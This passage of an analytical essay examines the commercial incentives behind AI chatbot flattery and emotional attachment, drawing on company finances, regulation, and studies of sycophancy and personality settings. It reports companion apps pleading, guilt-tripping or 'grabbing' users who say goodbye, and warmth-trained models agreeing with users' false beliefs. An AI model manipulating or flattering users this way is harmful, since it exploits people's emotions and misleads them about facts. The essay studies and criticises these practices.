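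The bankruptcy also does not show that restraint ruins a company. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that Character.AI's new chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". Court documents described in Finance.ua's *Первый громкий крах ИИ-стартапа. Почему Character. ai продают* show that the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on salaries in the first eight months of 2026, about $9.5 million a month. Its monthly revenue peaked at $5.3 million in August, according to Business Today's *Character.AI bankruptcy explained*, so it would have lost at least $4 million a month even without any lawsuits. Its actual losses were $8 million to $9 million a month, and legal costs may account for part of the difference.

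OpenAI dropped its planned erotica feature before anyone had used it. Altman announced the feature for verified adults in October 2025, with release probably planned for that December. In December, his "code red" memo told staff to put the core product first, as The Hans India's *OpenAI Pushes Back ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout* recounts. After another delay, OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely in March 2026, following objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, &amp; advisors revolt* (2026).

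OpenAI said it wanted to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). It also said it was concentrating on other products, the same reason it had given for closing its video app Sora, as TechSpot notes. Safety was therefore one motive among several. We can't tell how much revenue OpenAI gave up, but ChatGPT kept growing fast later that year without erotica.

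Microsoft has taken a similar position. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, said in October 2025 that the company would not build chatbots for erotica. Other companies have done the opposite. xAI's chatbot Grok has a "Spicy" mode for sexual material, and in July 2025 xAI added animated companions, including a flirtatious anime character called Ani. Meta lets people talk to AI characters on Instagram and its other apps. To test the game's prediction, we would need to know how many people who wanted these features left ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot to get them.

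### What an extra hour of conversation is worth

A company's incentive to sell warmth depends partly on who pays it, what they pay for and how much the conversations cost to run. In March, Anand told the news agency AFP that each new user was quite expensive to serve, unlike on the previous generation of technology platforms, according to ABC Color.

Character.AI shows how expensive engagement can be. People spent an average of two hours a day on it, according to Finance.ua, but in August each active user brought in about 44 cents and cost about 58 cents in computing. Advertising brought in $2.5 million that month, while computing had cost an average of $7 million a month since January. If an extra hour earned and cost the average amount, it brought in about 36 cents from advertising for each dollar spent on computing, so longer conversations lost money unless they led people to subscribe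 or buy something.

This could change quickly. Character.AI had cut its computing costs by almost half since late 2024, partly by switching to cheaper open models. If those costs had fallen another 64%, advertising alone would have covered them, and every extra hour of conversation would have been profitable, as it is for a social network.

Subscription revenue depends more on users' attachment to a product than on how much time they spend with it, so a feature that makes people reluctant to leave can be worth a lot to the company even if they use the product no more than before. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a candid chatbot keeps 90% of its subscribers each month and a flattering one keeps 92%. The average subscriber then stays for 1 / (1 − 0.90) = 10 months with the first and 12.5 months with the second. At $20 a month, the flattering version brings in $250 per subscriber instead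 of $200. Ignoring other costs, the company could spend up to $4 more a month on each subscriber's conversations without earning less.

Business customers weaken both incentives. An employer pays for work, so it loses money when an employee spends an hour chatting with an affectionate assistant. But a supplier that charges by the amount of text or computing can still profit from assistants that do more than necessary, such as the coding agents that kept rewriting clean programs when asked.

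These differences help explain the companies' choices about advertising. In January 2026 OpenAI announced advertisements for users of ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid plans, and each of the first brands committed at least $200,000, according to Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*. Microsoft already carried advertisements in Copilot. Soon afterwards, Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* promised that Claude would have none. It argued that "the most useful AI interaction might be a short one", but that even advertisements kept separate from the answers would give the company a reason to maximise the time people spend with Claude.

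Anthropic can afford this restraint more easily than a company with hundreds of millions of free users, because its revenue comes from business contracts and subscriptions. It also advertised the decision in a campaign timed for the Super Bowl, with the slogan "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." If enough customers value such a promise, restraint pays for itself, a possibility the game does not include. But the promise covers advertising, not warmth, and Anthropic still has a reason to keep users attached because it sells subscriptions. It also did not rule out changing the decision, saying it would explain its reasons if it ever had to revisit it.

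### Keeping users who say goodbye

Companion apps have a particularly strong reason to prolong conversations because their main product is the relationship. The best evidence that some use emotional pressure to do so comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025). The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of real conversations, 12 to 23% contained a farewell, and the share was higher in longer conversations.

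The researchers then tested six popular apps, using GPT-4o to write the user's side of the conversation. After four exchanges the simulated user said goodbye, and two people judged whether the app's reply was manipulative. Of the 200 replies collected from each app, they judged 59% manipulative for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI, 13.5% for Chai, and none for Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The paper's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish; including it lowers the figure to 31%.

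The researchers tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 American adults talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies based on the apps' own, and people could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one such exchange with a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

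| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Intention to quit (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to tell | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm and refuses to let go | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Begs the user to stay because it needs them | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

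All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one did, but not because people enjoyed them. The hint worked by making people curious, and it was as effective after five minutes of conversation as after 15. Anger explained some of the extra messages after every manipulative reply, but not the extra time, probably because people wrote short protests. In the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, about three quarters of the people repeated that they were leaving, and many stayed polite.

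A company that counted only messages would see all five cases as successes. In the game's terms, pleading and "grabbing" carry a penalty in lost trust that may be large enough to deter a company that looks beyond the first few minutes. The hint had the largest effect and no measurable penalty, so the market seems least able to deter the most effective tactic. People rated the hint as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but they were no more likely to say they would quit or warn others.

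These experiments can't show whether the tactics are profitable. The paper's "up to 14×" increase in engagement looks large partly because people who received a neutral goodbye sent almost nothing. The largest gain in time was 82 seconds, and for a company like Character.AI, another minute of conversation could cost more than it earns. De Freitas and colleagues didn't measure whether people came back the next day or quit. They also don't know whether companies wrote these replies into their products or the models learned them in training.

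### Rules that bind every company

A rule that applies to every company can impose the penalty that makes restraint each company's best choice whatever its rivals do, without leaving the most careful company at a disadvantage. China has gone furthest, with rules on human-like interaction services that came into force on 15 July 2026. The rules cover AI that imitates a person's character and keeps up an emotional relationship with the user. They forbid "excessively catering to users" and emotional manipulation that leads people to make unreasonable decisions against their own interests, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

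Other provisions address attachment more directly. Companies must remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use. They may not prolong a conversation when someone asks to leave, which would rule out the tactics De Freitas and colleagues found. They also may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative.

The rules protect adults too, but it is unclear how much flattery they cover. English versions differ on whether excessive catering to users is an offence in itself. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists it alongside inducing dependency and damaging relationships, suggesting that any one of the three would break the rules. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* interprets the rule as forbidding catering that leads to dependency or damages relationships.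 Under that interpretation, false praise for a business plan would break the rule on catering only if it had one of those effects. The rules also exclude work assistants and services that answer factual questions, unless they involve continuing emotional interaction. It is less clear whether they cover a general chatbot that gradually becomes a confidant.

The fines are too small to change a large company's choice. The maximum is 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, and it applies only when a violation endangers someone's life or health and causes harm. Regulators can impose a more serious penalty by suspending new registrations or ordering a company to stop the service.

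China's largest AI companies removed custom characters before finding out how strictly regulators would apply the rules. Just Security reports that Tencent's Yuanbao did so on 30 June, and ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen around 15 July. Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March and Qwen about 166 million. Because all three gave up the feature within weeks of one another, none could gain by keeping it. Companies struggle to reach this kind of joint restraint on their own.

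It also went further than the rules required, since adults may still have AI companions. Some users had ten days to part from a character they had talked to for two years or had modelled on a dead relative. But the restraint was incomplete, as ByteDance directed Doubao's users to its own companion app, Maoxiang, and smaller apps kept running. If people move to companies that regulators watch less closely, the rule will have had the same effect as a penalty on one company alone.

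American measures concentrate on children and suicide. The table gives their main requirements, most of them as described by Just Security.

| Measure | What it requires | Does it reach flattery of adults? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 (signed in 2025) | Tell people they are talking to AI if they might think otherwise; have procedures to prevent suicide and self-harm content; remind known minors to take breaks every three hours | No |
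| New York's companion law | Detect suicidal thoughts, refer people to crisis services and remind them that they are talking to a computer | No |
| Oregon and Washington laws (from January 2027) | Guard against suicide, self-harm and sexual exploitation; for minors, avoid tactics such as pretending to feel abandoned | No |
| Federal Trade Commission orders (September 2025) | Seven companies must explain how they test companion chatbots, protect children and warn users of risks | No, they only collect information |
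| Letter from state attorneys general (December 2025) | Asks AI companies for safeguards against sycophantic and delusional outputs | Yes, but it isn't binding |

A chatbot could meet every legal duty in this table and still tell an adult that a reckless plan is brilliant. Reminding people that they are talking to AI doesn't help much, since someone can know that and still believe the praise. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action almost a year into its inquiry. Oregon and Washington will restrict the guilt-inducing replies that De Freitas and colleagues studied, but only for minors. The researchers' experiments showed that such replies also work on adults.

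Lawmakers have good reasons to start with children, who have a stronger claim to protection. A rule about suicide is also easier to write than one about excessive agreement. A workable rule on flattery would probably rely on compulsory tests, as Cheng and colleagues suggest, with published results, because no regulator can judge millions of private conversations. The tests would need to cover personal advice, and regulators would need to change them regularly so that companies couldn't train their models just to pass them.

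Lawsuits could impose a penalty sooner. If the states that sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's agreeable design win, flattering adults could become expensive in the United States without a new law, and OpenAI's rivals would have reason to expect similar lawsuits.

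## Do selectable personalities settle the conflict?

If no single level of agreement suits everybody, the obvious solution is to let each user choose. People who hate compliments could pick a dry style and people who miss GPT-4o could pick a warm one, so the company would no longer have to disappoint either group. This works only if the model gives the same facts and the same verdict in every style.

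### From one default to a menu

OpenAI raised the idea of selectable personalities in its first post about the April 2025 update, writing that "a single default can't capture every preference". Users could already write custom instructions, and the company promised a choice of several default personalities.

In November 2025 OpenAI added styles called Professional, Candid and Quirky to ChatGPT, and on 19 December it added controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headings and lists, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. Users can set each control to more, less or default. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new personality settings let you pick the vibe* lists the other styles as Friendly, Efficient, Nerdy and Cynical. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o for good, it offered the Friendly style and the warmth control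 to people who had wanted to keep that model's manner.

None of the four controls sets how readily ChatGPT agrees with the user. The Candid style sounds like the closest option. A user who only turns down the warmth could get a colder chatbot that flatters just as much.

OpenAI says the settings change tone and style but not capabilities, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls*. OpenAI's help page, *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, adds that less warm answers stay as long and complete. The page's own examples don't quite support this. Asked for job interview tips, the warmer version opens with "You've got this" and recommends strong stories, practice and curiosity about the team. The less warm version also tells the user to research the company and confirm the logistics. These are short illustrations, not test results, but they show that advice can change along with tone.

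### Users on a line from blunt to agreeable

In 1929, the economist Harold Hotelling analysed competition by imagining shops along a street, with customers who prefer the nearest one. Economists now use the same model for tastes. Suppose chatbots sit on a line from 0 (blunt) to 10 (agreeable), and users' favourite points are spread evenly between 2 and 10. Suppose also that a user's dissatisfaction is the square of the distance between the chatbot's position and the user's favourite point.

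With a single default at 6, average dissatisfaction is 5.3. Two settings at 4 and 8 cut it to 1.3, and seven evenly spaced settings cut it to about 0.1. If the aim is to satisfy users' tastes, a short menu can do that for nearly everyone.

The result may differ if we measure distance from what would serve each user best on reflection. The table compares two invented cases.

| What would serve users best | Default at 6 (the average taste) | Default at 4 | Everyone picks their favourite |
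|---|---|---|---|
| A point 2 below each user's own favourite | 9.3 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| The same point, 4, for everyone | 4.0 | 0 | 9.3 |

In the first case, users all choose somewhat more agreeableness than is good for them, but free choice still works better than any single default because their tastes are related to their needs. In the second case, free choice is much worse than a well-chosen default because users' tastes are unrelated to their needs.

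Tone probably resembles the first case, since a grieving user and an impatient accountant may each know which manner suits them. Verdicts resemble the second, because a user's preference for hearing yes doesn't change how long four months' savings will last. A menu of personalities works well for tone but badly for verdicts, so it matters a great deal whether companies can change one without the other.

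### Competition for people who like confirmation

Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, put newspapers on a line of this sort. Their readers differ from those in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, who want only accuracy. These readers enjoy seeing their beliefs confirmed, although they also dislike blatant slant. If the evidence points to d and a newspaper reports n, a reader who believes b gets

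U = u − c · (n − d)² − k · (n − b)² − P

where u is the basic value of reading the news, c is how much the reader dislikes slant, k is how much they like confirmation, and P is the price. The report that pleases this reader most is a weighted average of belief and evidence:

n = (k · b + c · d) / (k + c)

For example, a user might rate her business plan 9 out of 10 when the evidence supports a 3. If k and c are equal, she would most like the chatbot to rate it 6.

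When all readers share a belief, two competing newspapers slant exactly as much as a monopolist would, and competition only lowers the price. When beliefs differ, competition makes the slant worse. If beliefs run evenly from −1 to 1, a monopolist slants towards 0, while two rivals slant towards −1.5 and 1.5, beyond their most extreme readers. The rivals move apart because they then compete less for the same readers and can charge more.

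That last result probably doesn't carry over to free chatbots, since it depends on competition over price. It also doesn't apply to a menu from one company. Mullainathan and Shleifer note that a monopolist with two newspapers would vary them to suit readers' tastes, but would not make either one more extreme than the most extreme readers.

The result for readers who share the same beliefs is more worrying, because a chatbot can slant each answer towards the one person reading it, whereas a newspaper prints one edition for thousands of people. Each conversation is then like a market in which all readers share the same beliefs, where competition doesn't reduce slant.

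Cross-checking also helps less with chatbots. In the model, a conscientious reader of two opposed newspapers gets all the facts, because each paper prints what the other omits. But if a woman asks two chatbots about a quarrel with her sister, both will favour her side and leave out the facts that her sister's chatbot would mention.

### Does training for warmth make a model less accurate?

The best-known test of whether tone can be separated from substance comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 1,617 donated conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each answer in a warmer style while keeping its meaning. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten answers and compared them with the original models on questions that have a correct answer.

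| Test | Rise in error rate after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

Error rates rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, from original rates of between 4% and 35%. The paper's summary gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, well above that average. The gap widened to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to 11.9 when the user mentioned feeling sad. In the paper's example, a user who is feeling down says the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees.

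Training on any new data can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better. The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), reported this test on only two models. The later paper's title is also more cautious, replacing "makes" with "can reduce".

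Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, object that the study had no control trained on the original answers with their tone unchanged. They ran this control on three small models, using almost ten times as many conversations as the study. On the trivia, falsehood and medical tests that both studies used, accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 points with unchanged answers and 5.9 points with warm ones. On this evidence, the warm tone did not add to the average loss of accuracy, although two of the three models lost four more points on trivia with warm answers than with unchanged ones.

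The objection is a good one, but it doesn't fully refute the original finding. Cold rewriting used the same conversations and did little harm, so the conversations alone can't explain the losses in the larger models. Shi and colleagues also can't say much about sycophancy, because their models gave the sycophantic answer more than 90% of the time before any training and could hardly get worse. Running the neutral control on the five original models would settle most of the disagreement.

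### Instructions that change the tone

Both studies retrained models, but a personality setting probably works more like a written instruction. OpenAI's *Shaping your agent’s personality* compares ChatGPT's presets to the instructions that developers give a model. When Ibrahim and colleagues used only instructions to make models warmer, the losses were smaller and less consistent, though one model still lost up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs.

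Shi and colleagues found that the effect of telling a model to be warm depended heavily on the model and the task. A general instruction to be warm lowered GPT-4o mini's trivia score from 73% to 62%. The same instruction raised a small Llama model's mathematics score from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the detail in the instruction helped the model reason. But it halved that model's score on medical reasoning. GPT-4o mini avoided the losses when it was told to be warm about feelings and direct about facts.

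A user's distress can also change a model's answers without any instruction. When the researchers added emotional remarks to medical questions, the Llama model's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%. It sometimes referred the user to crisis services instead of answering.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in longer conversations. A simulated user pressed each of eight models over five messages, and an AI judge scored two failures separately: giving in without good reason, and responding badly to what the user had shared, for instance by ignoring their hurt. The table shows how often two of the models failed under different instructions.

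| Instruction | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash: poor response to feelings | GPT-6 Astra: sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra: poor response to feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Put accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Be accurate and acknowledge feelings | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 0.9% at most |

Someone who picks a blunt style to avoid flattery may therefore get a chatbot that is honest but ignores their distress. The last row is more encouraging, because one instruction made a model more candid without making it colder. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote that instruction to do well on their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. They also tested their own instructions rather than ChatGPT's presets, though OpenAI could easily run the same conversations through each of its styles.

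### Who picks the warmest setting

The people most at risk from flattery may also be the most likely to choose it. Suppose that 5% of users are vulnerable, and that 40% of them pick the warmest setting, compared with 10% of everyone else. Vulnerable people then make up about 17% of that setting's users. If warm models make more mistakes with sad users, as Ibrahim and colleagues found, the setting would do the most harm to the people most likely to choose it.

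Vulnerable people may plausibly choose this way, but heavy use of ChatGPT by lonely people doesn't prove that they do. Some would also choose well. For example, a disabled user who finds a neutral tone hard to follow may get help from a warmer one. The company could keep the setting available and watch more closely for signs of crisis in conversations that use it, though this would cause more false alarms.

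Most people will probably never open the personality menu, just as only 7% of Plus subscribers selected a reasoning model before GPT-5. If the same share changed their chatbot's personality, 93% would keep the default.

This weakens the claim that a menu leaves the decision to users, but a menu can still lower the commercial cost of a safer default. A company that fears losing people who love warmth can make the default more candid and let those people change it. If the company instead uses the menu as an excuse to set the default by ratings alone, a safer default becomes less likely.

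Memory can undo a user's choice of personality without the user noticing. ChatGPT's personality settings work alongside its saved memories, so someone who picks Candid may still get answers that lean towards the views those memories reveal. Bhattacharjee and colleagues saw answers lean this way when they gave models user profiles. Companies should therefore test each personality with a full memory as well as an empty one.

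### A floor of honesty

The most promising reply to these objections is to let users choose how the chatbot speaks, but keep the verdict, the main reasons for it and any serious warning the same in every style. The Friendly and Cynical styles would both tell the aspiring novelist that four months' savings are too little.

OpenAI's published rules partly address this. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, includes honesty and transparency among its principles. After the April 2025 update, the company promised more safeguards for both. It also said that users should be able to adjust ChatGPT's behaviour only as far as is "safe and feasible".

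A minimum standard that forbids only false statements would be too low. Mullainathan and Shleifer give two invented news reports about a rise in unemployment from 6.1% to 6.3%. One warns of recession and the other predicts a recovery. Both slant the news through their choice of facts and experts, without stating anything false. A chatbot could praise a business plan the same way, by making true remarks about its strengths and leaving out its costs.

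The floor should therefore cover what an answer omits and what it emphasises. A useful model is a rule from Pulipaka and colleagues under which an answer fails if it opens by saying a draft looks good and buries the serious objection among minor edits. A company could test every style on the same thousand questions and publish how often the verdict changed or a warning was left out.

Some users will say they want a cheerleader and know what they are getting. A company can offer that as openly labelled role-play, which deceives nobody, but it shouldn't sell cheerleading as advice in a friendly voice.

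### Randomly assigned defaults

A company could test the effects of a warm default by randomly giving new users either a warm or a neutral one and leaving them free to change it. It would measure satisfaction, regret about advice and signs of distress over several months, then compare the two groups by their original default, including users who switched. Comparing users by the setting they chose could make the warmest setting look harmful just because troubled people preferred it.

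Suppose that 90% of the first group and 10% of the second end up using the warm setting, and that 6.0% of the first group and 5.2% of the second later regret advice they followed. If the default affects regret only through the setting people use, the warm setting's effect is

(6.0 − 5.2) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 1 percentage point

This estimate covers only people who keep the default they are given, whereas the first objection is about those who would seek out the warm setting anyway. To study them, the company could introduce a new, warmer setting and give it immediately to a random half of the people who ask for it, and a month later to the rest. If the first group were more satisfied than the second during that month and no worse off, the case for letting people choose would be much stronger. If they were more satisfied but regretted more of the advice they followed, letting people choose would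 have met demand without removing the harm.
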